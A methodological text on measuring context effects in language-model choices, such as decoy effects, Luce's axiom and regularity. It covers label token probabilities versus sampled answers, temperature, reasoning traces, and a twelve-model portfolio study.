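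The experimenter can make A and B nearly equally likely by varying one attribute and estimating the value at which the odds are even. Suppose A is chosen with probability 0.60 when B costs $650 and 0.45 when B costs $600. The log-odds of A against B are then 0.41 and −0.20, and a straight line between them crosses zero at about $617. The price of B's decoy must also change, to $667, so that it stays $50 above B's. Buchanan and Foster similarly improved an asset in steps until it overtook a fixed one, and the odds crossed 1:1 in all twelve models.

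The right step size depends on the model. Buchanan and Foster estimate that an extra percentage point of expected return moves the log-odds by up to 1.5 nats in Gemma 4 31B and by less than 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. A one-point step could therefore move the probability that Gemma chooses an option from about 0.32 to 0.68, skipping every close choice in between. Options with mirror-image attributes still need tuning, because models did not choose some of Valkanova and Yordanov's evenly matched candidates close to 50% of the time.

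Tuning separately for each model also gives the models different menus, so a difference in their shifts may come from the menus. Buchanan and Foster therefore used the same menus for every model, which made their measurements somewhat less precise.

### The cost of selecting them

A test on close choices supports claims only about close choices. Rajput and colleagues measured shifts only on the 647 contested messages out of 2,500 and give no estimate for the rest.

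Selecting pairs that look nearly tied can also create a false effect. Suppose a model picks A over B 65% of the time on each of 1,000 flight pairs. The experimenter collects 20 answers per pair and keeps the pairs where A won 9, 10 or 11 times. About 218 pairs qualify by luck, and A's average share in those answers is 0.52. The experimenter then adds a placebo option that the model never picks and that has no influence on its choices, and collects 20 new answers for each pair kept. A's share returns to about 0.65. Compared with the first answers, A appears to have gained 13 percentage points, which looks like a shift of 0.54 nats and a failure of regularity.

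This is regression to the mean. The selected answers were close partly by chance, so new answers will tend to be less close. The solution is to select the pairs with one set of answers and then collect new answers for both menus. The new baseline will be 0.65, so the choices are less close than they seemed, but the false shift disappears. Without new answers, the false shifts cancel in the average if half the pairs favour A and half favour B, but they still inflate any measure that ignores direction, such as the typical size of a shift or the number of changed favourites.

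Reading exact probabilities removes sampling noise, but selecting close pairs can still bias the result. A prompt's wording may push the odds towards B on a pair where the model would usually favour A. Selecting pairs that look close under that wording picks out such cases, and the push may vanish when the list changes. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal this, because it gives the same probabilities every time. It is safer to select with one prompt and measure with others, as Rajput and colleagues did. They selected their messages in a separate run with the full list of labels, excluded that run from their measurements, and then compared new prompts with two and three labels.

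A placebo also gives some protection here. If the decoy and placebo shifts are measured from the same faulty baseline, subtracting one from the other cancels the error.

### Adding, removing and ranking

Adding C to {A, B} and removing C from {A, B, C} involve the same two menus. If each prompt starts a new conversation, the other menu is not in the model's context, and the two procedures differ only in the sign of the shift. If both prompts are in one conversation, the procedures are different experiments, because the model's first answer is in its context and it may repeat that answer.

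In practice, adding and removing tend to involve different options. An experimenter who adds an option can make it so poor that the model hardly ever picks it. Removal usually starts from an existing list, such as the survey answers in *Measuring the Machine*, and the removed option may be a popular one or one that gives the others part of their meaning. Removing a popular option makes the test less precise. If C, the option to be removed, gets 90% of 200 sampled answers, only 20 are left for estimating the odds between A and B. At even odds, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.45 nats, compared with 0.14 if all 200 answers had gone to A or B.

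Asking for a full ranking avoids this loss, since every answer places A above B or below it. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, used this method in an early test of independence on language models. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ranked the answers to 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions from best to worst. They ranked all four answers, and then ranked three after Zhao and colleagues had removed one. To compare the two rankings, Zhao and colleagues deleted the missing answer from the longer one and computed

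similarity = 1 − d/(2n),

where d is the edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one ranking into the other, and n is the number of options. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 50 to 66 when the missing answer was the correct one and 65 to 81 when it was a wrong one. Changing only the labels, for example from letters to Roman numerals, gave 87 to 93.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that removing the correct answer significantly alters how the models rank the rest, but rankings could change more when the correct answer is removed than when a wrong one is, even if the correct answer had no special influence. This would happen with a model that always ranked the correct answer first and ordered the three wrong answers arbitrarily in each prompt. With a wrong answer removed, the correct answer would stay first and only the other two could change places, whereas with the correct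 answer removed, all three remaining answers could. By the formula, this alone produces a gap of 11 to 17 points, depending on which changes count as a single edit. The models' actual gaps were about 7 to 20 points.

By the same formula, two random rankings of three options have an average similarity of at least 67, but all five models scored below that when the correct answer was missing. It is unlikely that all five did worse than chance, so the published scores may come from a somewhat different calculation.

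Even a well-computed ranking score gives little information about probabilities. Zhao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each prompt gave one ranking. A would rank above B whether the model favoured it by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Researchers can therefore use such rankings to test for reversals, but not to test Luce's axiom or regularity. They could instead sample many rankings and count how often each option comes first, but first place in a ranking may not match a direct choice. For each of the five models, accuracy differed by about 5 or 6 points between the top-ranked answer and an answer picked on its own. When the models ranked from worst to best, the full order matched the original in only 28% to 45% of cases.

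### Options the model has met before

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about decoys. A model that recognises a well-known example might repeat the published result, or it might resist the decoy because it has learned that being swayed by one is a mistake. Familiar options can therefore make a model look more human or more consistent than it is. A placebo does not remove this problem, since the model may recognise the decoy menu but not the placebo menu.

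In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a decoy experiment with newly written options. The participants were 501 people and their digital twins, which were copies of GPT-4.1 each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Each person and each twin made three imaginary purchases. One was between two products, one added a decoy, and one added an option that made the target a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and telephone plans, described by price and quality, and the order of the purchases varied.

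The people showed an attraction effect (a coefficient of 0.18 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.01), but the twins did not (−0.24, p = 0.10). The people showed no clear compromise effect (0.06, p = 0.38), and the twins showed a reversed one (−0.54, p < 0.001).

These results do not show that the twins were free of context effects. Overall, the twins' odds of choosing the target were about 17 times the people's, so where a person would choose the target half the time, a twin would choose it about 94% of the time. This leaves a decoy almost no room to raise the figure. The reversed compromise effect may not be a real reversal, because the measure was the target's share of all choices, which falls when the third product takes choices from the target. If the third product took 10% of all choices, the target's share would fall from 94% to 85% under Luce's axiom, without any context effect. A placebo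 and a more evenly matched pair of products would have helped to separate these explanations.

Even when the options are new, a model can still recognize the design of an experiment. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues tested a published finding that people share true headlines more selectively after thinking about accuracy, but they replaced the original political headlines with entertaining ones. The 1,003 people no longer showed the effect, but their twins did, as the earlier work would predict. The twins may have reproduced the finding from training data, or entertainment may affect their choices less than it affects people's, which is closer to Peng and colleagues' explanation. To measure the effect of familiarity, an experimenter would have to give the same model a well-known decoy problem and a new one with equally close options, and compare the shifts.

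## Reading the choice from token probabilities or sampled answers

An experimenter can get P(A) and P(B) from a model by reading the probabilities it gives to the tokens that name the options, or by sampling many answers and counting them. Reading the probabilities takes one call per prompt and involves no sampling error. The two methods can disagree, and only counting is possible with some of the newest commercial models.

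### Label probabilities

The experimenter first fixes the answer slot, the position where the next token should name an option. This usually means prefilling the model's reply, that is, writing its opening words, such as "I choose Option". Without a prefill, the model might begin with "Sure" or "The cheaper flight", and the probability of "A" at that position would be a poor measure of its choice.

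The next step is to add up the probabilities of the tokens that spell each label, because most models have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after the prefill, with flights A and B on the menu.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "A" with a leading space | 0.37 |
| "A" alone | 0.03 |
| "B" with a leading space | 0.33 |
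| "B" alone | 0.02 |
| All other tokens | 0.25 |

Summed over their spellings, the label probabilities are 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so the odds are 1.14. Counting only the letters without a space would give odds of 1.5. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed similar sums for models asked to name a random number, and warns that scoring only one spelling gives a plausible but wrong answer, with no sign of the error in the output.

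The 0.25 on all other tokens is stray mass. The experimenter records it for every prompt, then renormalises by dividing each label's probability by the labels' total of 0.75, which gives 0.533 for A and 0.467 for B. Ansari discarded any result where the valid answers had a total probability below 0.0001, and required at least 0.10 for the main analyses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning.

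The labels also have to differ in their first token. "Flight A" and "Flight B" both begin with "Flight", so the probability of that token can't separate them. Ansari had a related problem with numbers, because "1" is also the start of "17", and solved it by multiplying the probability of each full number by the probability that the model stops there. A single letter can also be ambiguous, because "A" is an English word. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B opened some replies with phrases like "A clever question!". A prefill ending in "Option" makes such openings unlikely.

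Whitespace can also appear where the answer token should be. Prompts for chat models wrap each message in fixed text, and for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B this text lacked a final space. Guo and colleagues found that the most likely next token was then often a space or a new line. When the missing space was added, the expected kind of answer appeared in that position.

### Sampled choices

To sample choices, the experimenter sends the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and sorts every reply into one of the options, a refusal or an invalid answer. Suppose 200 calls produce 105 choices of A, 75 of B, 12 refusals and 8 replies that name no flight. A's share of the 180 valid choices is 0.583. The binomial standard error is

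√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.583 × 0.417/180) = 0.037,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.66. The 20 other replies correspond to stray mass, and the experimenter should report them separately for each menu.

This formula wrongly gives an error of zero when an option never appears. An added option that looks unused may still have some probability. If the model doesn't choose flight C in any of 200 valid replies, C's probability could be as high as about 1.5%, the value at which it would have a 5% chance of never appearing in 200 replies.

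Replies can be hard to sort by option. If option B is a four-hour flight, a program that searches for the first capital letter would record "A four-hour flight would suit you better" as a choice of A. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of sorting models' replies to opinion survey questions. Matching text strings agreed with human readers on 55% of replies, while a language model trained on about 1,000 labelled replies agreed on 99%. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a sorting program with separate codes for refusing, not knowing and finding no correct answer. Without such codes, a program may assign these replies to one of the options.

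### What stray mass does to each test

Suppose adding flight C makes the model more likely to begin its answer with an option's letter, so the total probability of all other first tokens falls from 0.25 to 0.08.

| Menu | Raw P(A) | Raw P(B) | Raw P(C) | Outside the menu | Renormalised P(A) | P(A)/P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.40 | 0.35 | | 0.25 | 0.533 | 1.14 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.522 | 1.14 |

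The odds between A and B don't change, so Luce's axiom holds whether or not the experimenter renormalises. But stray mass does affect a regularity test. The raw probability of A rises by eight points, which appears to violate regularity, while the renormalised probability falls by about one. Stray mass of this size does occur. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study, which used both readouts, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the menu.

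Guo and colleagues show that a token's raw probability can give very different results from its ratio to the alternative. The software library lm-polygraph asks a model whether its own answer to a question is true, and uses the raw probability of the token "True" as a measure of confidence. On three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, because the models were about to write a letter instead of either word. On trivia questions, the raw probability of "True" was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 47% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised this to 86%.

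Renormalising assumes that the replies outside the menu would have split between the options in the same proportions as the rest. If the stray tokens begin sentences such as "The faster one", those replies also contain choices. A's share of all replies in the example could then be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.65 in the shorter menu and from 0.48 to 0.56 in the longer one, so it could have either risen or fallen.

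If declining to choose is a real option in both menus, however, the shorter menu is effectively {A, B, decline}, and the rise from 0.40 to 0.48 violates regularity. Renormalising would hide that violation. Reading a few dozen unrestricted replies to each menu shows which case applies.

Renormalising can also hide that a model gave almost no probability to the permitted answers. Guo and colleagues gave models a prompt that quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave nearly all its probability to the letter "A", its answer to the quoted question, and about five parts in a trillion to the five numbers together. Renormalising over the five numbers gives "50" a probability of 98%.

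Across 240 passages and three Qwen3 models, forecasts computed this way were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right. Prefilling the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the typical mass on the numbers to over 0.99 in the main test of these models, and the forecasts became somewhat informative, ranking a correct reader above a wrong one 62% of the time. A routing prompt that quotes a customer's message could fail in the same way if the message contains its own question. Low mass doesn't prove that the odds are meaningless, as the comparison of "True" with "False" shows, but the experimenter has to check them against something else, such as sampled answers.

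### First tokens and written answers

Before prefilling became common, many studies asked a multiple-choice question and took the most likely option letter at the start of the reply as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested whether this letter matched the answer the model then wrote. They asked six models fine-tuned to follow instructions 414 opinion questions, each with its options in ten different orders.

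For Llama 2 7B, the most likely first letter differed from the written answer up to 66% of the time. The mismatch fell to 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since a model that writes a refusal still has a most likely letter, but many mismatches had other causes. On exam questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 9% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on these questions was 41% when scored by its written answers and 35% when scored by its first letters.

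Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the choice read from token probabilities differed from the written answer on 10% of exam questions for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. This was partly because they read the wrong token position, since Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading a later token helped slightly, but these models' written answers still changed less than their token-based choices when the options were reordered.

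These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and some newer models have less of this problem on ordinary questions. In one of their experiments, Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer lettered reading questions. The most likely letter matched the written answer in every case where they could identify a written answer. This doesn't show that the probabilities match, because it covers only the top answer, and the first position can still be badly misleading, as it was for the prompt with the quoted question.

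Instruction tuning has also made the probabilities more concentrated. Ansari asked models for a random integer from 1 to 30 and compared 15 tuned models with their base models. Every tuned model had a less even distribution than its base model. The largest change was in Gemma 3 4B, whose probability of answering 17 rose from about 3% to 99.96%, and the smallest was in SmolLM2 1.7B, whose distribution became only slightly less even. Choosing between flights is a different task, but there too a model may give one answer nearly all the probability when there is little reason to prefer it.

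*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports similar concentration in the first tokens of replies to maths problems. Qwen2.5 7B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.65, and its twentieth most likely about 0.00001. Yet forcing the model to start with the twentieth lowered its accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%. A very high first-token probability is therefore weak evidence that the alternatives are worse. Gemma 4 31B's first-token probabilities were far more concentrated after tuning than before, and reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the top token's probability further. Different first tokens also led to different continuations, which is a reason to use the same prefill for every menu.

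When a model almost always chooses the same option, reading label probabilities is better than sampling for detecting small shifts. If a model chooses A over B with probability 99.96% and adding C moves the log-odds 0.44 nats towards B, the expected number of choices of B in 200 samples rises only from 0.08 to 0.12. The label probabilities show the shift clearly, although it would almost never change an answer.

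### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The label probabilities at the start of such a reply are useless. Ansari found that Qwen3 0.6B, in its default mode, assigned 99.97% of the probability to the marker that opens its reasoning and about six parts in a quadrillion to valid answers.

Reading the label after the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The model's choice probability is an average over all the traces it might write,

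P(A | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(A | x, r),

where x is the prompt and r is a trace. Suppose 70% of traces argue for flight A and end with a 0.99 probability of answering "A", while 30% argue for B and end with a probability of 0.02. The choice probability is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.699. An experimenter who generates one trace and reads the label will see either 0.99 or 0.02, and neither is close. The log-odds should be 0.84 nats, but the reading is either 4.6 or −3.9.

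The experimenter therefore has to sample many complete replies. If the provider returns token probabilities after the reasoning, averaging them over traces is slightly more precise than counting answers, with 6% less variance in this example. The experimenter must average the probabilities themselves. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 2.05 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.89.

As with pooled prompts, the averaged odds between A and B can change when C is added, even if the odds after each trace stay the same. But the regularity guarantee for pooled prompts doesn't hold here, because a model that sees C may write a different mix of traces. If the share of traces arguing for A falls from 70% to 55%, P(A) falls to 0.55 even if the label probabilities after each kind of trace don't change. This is a real effect of the menu on the model's choice, but a readout that skips the reasoning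 would miss it.

Experimenters can turn reasoning off in some models. The label probabilities then describe the model's immediate answer rather than a choice made after reasoning. Ansari turned reasoning off in Qwen3 by closing the reasoning section in the prompt, and cautions that the results may not apply to the default mode.

### Which models still return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token. Commercial providers have been more restrictive. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while no token probabilities were available for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

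Developers on OpenAI's forum report that its later models return log probabilities only in some settings. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from most of the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models don't support log probabilities, but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes GPT-5.1 returning them with its reasoning effort set to "none". It returned an empty list when the user also required a fixed answer format, which would be natural to use in a menu experiment. GPT-4.1 returned log probabilities with or without the fixed format. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the newer models also return log probabilities only with that setting, experimenters can only sample answers from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

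Google added token probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro stopped working, and one adds that requests to Gemini 2.5 then stopped working too. Buchanan and Foster (2026) still obtained token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Since access can end without notice, it is safest to test it with a single call and to collect responses to both menus at the same time.

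A list of the 20 most likely tokens usually includes the answer labels, and *MORABLES* reports that it consistently did. If a decoy's label is missing, its probability is below that of the twentieth token, and the odds between A and B are unaffected. If B's label is missing, the experimenter knows only a lower limit for the odds of A over B.

### Checking that the readouts agree

An experimenter who has both token probabilities and sampled answers can check one against the other. If A's renormalised label probability is 0.70, then 200 valid samples should contain 140 choices of A on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 6.5. About 95% of the time, the count will be between 127 and 153. Out of 40 prompts, roughly two should fall outside their 95% ranges by chance.

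The check has limited power. If the model's true rate of choosing A in its written answers is 75%, the share of A in 200 samples will fall outside the range only about 28% of the time. The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 is 0.25 nats in log-odds, as large as many of the menu effects an experimenter might be looking for. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 640 samples.

If the samples continue from the same prefill at the same temperature, the two readouts measure the same distribution, so a clear disagreement points to a mistake. The usual causes are a missing spelling of a label, a fault in the program that sorts the answers, or a setting that differs between the calls. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would turn a label probability of 0.70 into 0.84. Ansari ran this kind of check on 5,000 replies from Qwen3 0.6B. The computed probability of a valid answer was 15.0%, and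 14.4% of the samples were valid. The most common number had a computed share of 57.9% of valid answers and a sampled share of 58.7%. Both gaps are within sampling error.

If the samples are unrestricted replies, a disagreement between them and the label probabilities may reflect a real difference in what the model chooses. The label probabilities describe what it would choose if forced to answer at once, while the samples describe what it chooses when it can reply freely. An average of the two would not describe any actual use of the model. Experimenters should use the samples if the program they are studying acts on written replies, and the label probabilities if it reads token probabilities. Choosing before they see the results prevents them from picking whichever readout shows a violation.

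A violation can also appear in only one readout. Suppose a model opens 60% of its free replies with a letter and the rest with a sentence comparing the flights. Both kinds of reply choose A 60% of the time from the shorter menu. Adding a placebo that the model never picks leaves the letter replies unchanged, but the comparison replies now choose A 40% of the time. The label probabilities show no shift, while A's share of the written answers falls from 0.60 to 0.52, a shift of −0.33 nats in log odds. The opposite can happen if only 5% of replies start with a letter. If the placebo doubles the odds of A among those replies, the label probabilities shift by 0.69 nats, while A's overall share rises by less than one percentage point.

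Wang, Ma and colleagues found that changing the prompt affected Llama 2 70B's first-token probabilities and its written answers differently. When they added a sample question whose answer was "C", the most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

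In a menu experiment, it matters more that the two readouts match on the log-odds shift between menus than that they match on any one menu. If the label probability of A is 0.70 in both menus and its sampled share is 0.80 in both, the readouts differ by 0.54 nats on each menu, but both show no shift from adding C. With 200 choices of A or B per menu at a probability of 0.70, the sampled shift has a standard error of 0.22 nats, so only large differences between the two readouts' shifts will be detectable.

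## Setting the temperature and measuring run-to-run noise

The size of a log-odds shift depends on the temperature, whichever readout the experimenter uses. Many hosted models return different probabilities when given the same prompt twice, and these differences inflate the average size of the measured shifts.

### Temperature and single-token choices

For a single-token choice, the log-odds shift is the change in the gap between the scores of "A" and "B", divided by the temperature τ. If the gap rises from 0.405 to 0.847, the shift is 0.44 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.22 at 2. A positive temperature rescales the shift but can't create or remove one, so whether Luce's axiom holds doesn't depend on temperature. Neither do reversals between A and B, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is higher.

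The result of a regularity test depends on the temperature. Changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here is one pair of prompts at three temperatures.

| Temperature | P(A), P(B) without C | P(A), P(B), P(C) with C | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.32 | holds |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | holds |
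| 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.77, 0.07, 0.15 | fails |

At a temperature of 1, adding C raises the odds of A against B from even to 1.8, but C takes enough of the choices to keep A's share below 0.50. At 0.25, A's lead over B and C is large enough to put its share above the 0.50 it had without C. A's share crosses 0.50 at a temperature of about 0.71.

Lowering the temperature can create a regularity violation but never remove one. Let r be P(B)/P(A) in the smaller menu, and let b and c be P(B)/P(A) and P(C)/P(A) in the larger one. A's probability rises exactly when b + c < r. If that is true at a temperature of 1, then for any lower temperature, with α = 1/τ,

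b^α + c^α ≤ (b + c)^α < r^α,

so A's probability still rises. At very high temperatures A gets close to 1/2 of the smaller menu and 1/3 of the larger, and every violation disappears. A claim that a model satisfies regularity is therefore incomplete without the temperature.

At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the label with the highest score. Suppose adding C cuts A's lead over B from 0.3 to 0.1. The model answers A both times, so its answers don't show the change. If an equally large change takes the lead from 0.1 to −0.1, the model switches from always answering A to always answering B. At a temperature of 1, the two changes look similar, with A's share of the choices between A and B falling from 0.574 to 0.525 in the first case and from 0.525 to 0.475 in the second.

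An experimenter who samples answers can reduce the number of calls by adjusting the temperature. If A has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, B rarely appears. Doubling the temperature halves the shift in log-odds but raises B's share from 1% to 9%, so detecting the shift takes only about half as many samples. The higher temperature also gives more probability to tokens outside the menu. When the options are nearly tied, a lower temperature is more efficient. Both menus need the same temperature, and the experimenter should multiply the measured shift by that temperature before comparing it with results obtained at temperature 1.

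### Longer answers and truncated sampling

This conversion works only when the choice is a single token. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Price" 60% of the time and "Time" 40% of the time. After "Price" it picks flight A with probability 0.7, and after "Time" it always picks B, so A's overall probability is 0.42. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Price" rises to 0.69 and that of A after "Price" to 0.84, so A's overall probability becomes 0.58. Applying the conversion directly to 0.42 would give 0.34.

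Whether the shift is zero can then depend on the temperature. Suppose adding flight C, which the model never picks, makes it answer immediately. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses A with probability 0.42 with or without C, so the log-odds shift is zero. At 0.5, it chooses A with probability 0.58 without C and 0.34 with it, a shift of −0.99 nats.

One reason is that B's probability is a sum over two different replies, and the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. The other is that the software rescales the probabilities after every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the probability of a whole reply x at temperature τ as

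p(x)^(1/τ) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where p(x) is its probability at a temperature of 1 and Z_t is the sum used for rescaling at token t. These sums depend on the text so far. In the example, the sum for the second token is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 after "Price" and 1 after "Time", and dividing by the smaller number favours replies that begin with "Price". *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general tendency: a low temperature favours tokens that can lead to several continuations, even if each is unlikely. On the final token there is no later text to matter. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that token-by-token scaling and scaling of the whole reply agree there. The 1/τ rule therefore still applies to a label that follows one fixed reasoning trace, but not to the average over traces.

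Letting a model reason can make its choices more decisive. When Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, an extra percentage point of return had a larger effect on the log-odds of choosing an option in all four. The increase ranged from 4% in Gemma 2 9B to almost fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. The models' estimated risk aversion also changed, which a lower temperature could not have caused in a single-token choice, because it magnifies the effects of risk and return by the same factor.

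Top-p sampling causes a different problem, since it can create false violations of regularity. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, discards the rest and rescales. Surviving tokens keep their ratios, but a discarded option's probability becomes zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. A alone exceeds the threshold, so the model never answers B. If we add an option C that takes 5% and Luce's axiom holds, A falls to 0.8835 and B to 0.0665. A is now below the threshold, so B survives and gets 7% of the sampled answers after rescaling. Adding C appears to have raised B's share by seven percentage points, even though B's underlying probability fell. Setting p to 1, as Buchanan and Foster did, avoids this by keeping every token.

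### Twelve models and a worse investment

In their portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five commercial models in June 2026, all without reasoning. Each menu offered investments with expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%. The independence test adds a third investment that is worse than the other two. For this test, they swapped the positions of the options and combined the results, which removes any constant bonus for a position.

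They turned each log-odds shift into a score,

2 / (1 + exp|shift|),

and averaged the scores over menus. A shift of zero scores 1, and a shift of 1.1 nats, which triples the odds, scores 0.5. Separately, they estimated how many nats one percentage point of expected return is worth to each model, using other menus. The table sets these two results beside a rough conversion of each average score into nats and then into points of return. Buchanan and Foster do not make this conversion.

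| Model | Independence score | Implied shift (nats) | Nats per point of return | Implied shift (points of return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
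| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best score and Gemma 4 31B the worst, but their order reverses when the effect is measured in points of return. Adding the bad investment had the same effect on Llama's choices between the other two investments as a 4.1-point change in return, compared with 1.8 points for Gemma. Llama scores well largely because its choices respond weakly to everything on the menu, including returns.

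The score depends on the temperature as well as the model. At a temperature of 0.1, a shift of 0.16 nats becomes 1.6 nats, and Llama's score would fall from 0.92 to about 0.34. The shift in nats is the right measure for someone who samples answers at a temperature of 1, because it determines how far the probabilities move. At a temperature of zero, only the sign of the gap matters, so a shift equivalent to a 4.1-point difference in return can overturn larger differences than one equivalent to 1.8 points.

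Converting an average score to a shift gives a smaller result than averaging the shifts. For example, if half the menus shift by 2 nats and half don't shift at all, the average score is 0.62, which converts to 0.80 nats instead of 1. Sampling error makes the shifts for most of the commercial models too large, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate those models' odds from 50 answers to each three-option menu. With that many answers, a model whose odds were even and never changed would get an average score of only about 0.85, since chance differences in either direction lower the score. The comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B has no sampling error because both models are open-weight, with exact scores for each label. Their reversal also appears under two other prompt wordings, where the same arithmetic gives about 10 and 11 points for Llama and 1.6 and 1.3 for Gemma.

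Buchanan and Foster attribute the low scores to position effects. The models that most favoured one position when both options were identical, such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B, tended to score worst on independence, which suggests that the same sensitivity to position makes the odds likely to change when more options are added. The pattern has clear exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the strongest position preferences but scored 0.802, while Gemma 2 9B had one of the weakest and scored 0.327.

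Scale fits the open-weight models better. Ranking those seven by nats per point of return reverses their ranking on independence, except that Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are out of place. Scale doesn't fit the commercial models, among which Gemini has both the largest scale and the best score. Both explanations can be true, since a model with widely spaced scores may have large position effects in nats for the same reason it has large menu effects.

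Buchanan and Foster separated scale from other differences between models by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but different scales. The independence score was 0.948 when a point of return was worth 1 nat, 0.857 at 2 nats and 0.496 at 4. Scale alone would have lowered the score only to about 0.80 at 4 nats, so the effect of the added investment must also have grown in points of return, from about 0.10 to 0.28. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger scale makes the model more sensitive to the exact content of each option, so that adding one leads it to re-evaluate the others.

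Training can also reduce the violations themselves. An earlier version of the training, which mainly targeted the odds between two investments, gave a score of 0.355. Adding penalties for changing those odds when a worse investment was added to the menu, along with several other consistency penalties and more training, raised the score to 0.948. The scale rose from 0.73 to 1.00, so a smaller scale can't explain the improvement. The score greatly understates how much more stable this model is than the original Llama 3.1 8B. It is only slightly higher, at 0.948 against 0.920, but the implied shift fell from 4.1 points of return to about 0.1.

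### Why identical calls differ

The same prompt often produces different answers even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw. A language model computes its scores from many sums, and computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

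Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the same prompt can get slightly different scores mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits each long sum into parts, and so how it rounds. A common explanation is that a graphics processor's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, but the article argues that this is not the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because the seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

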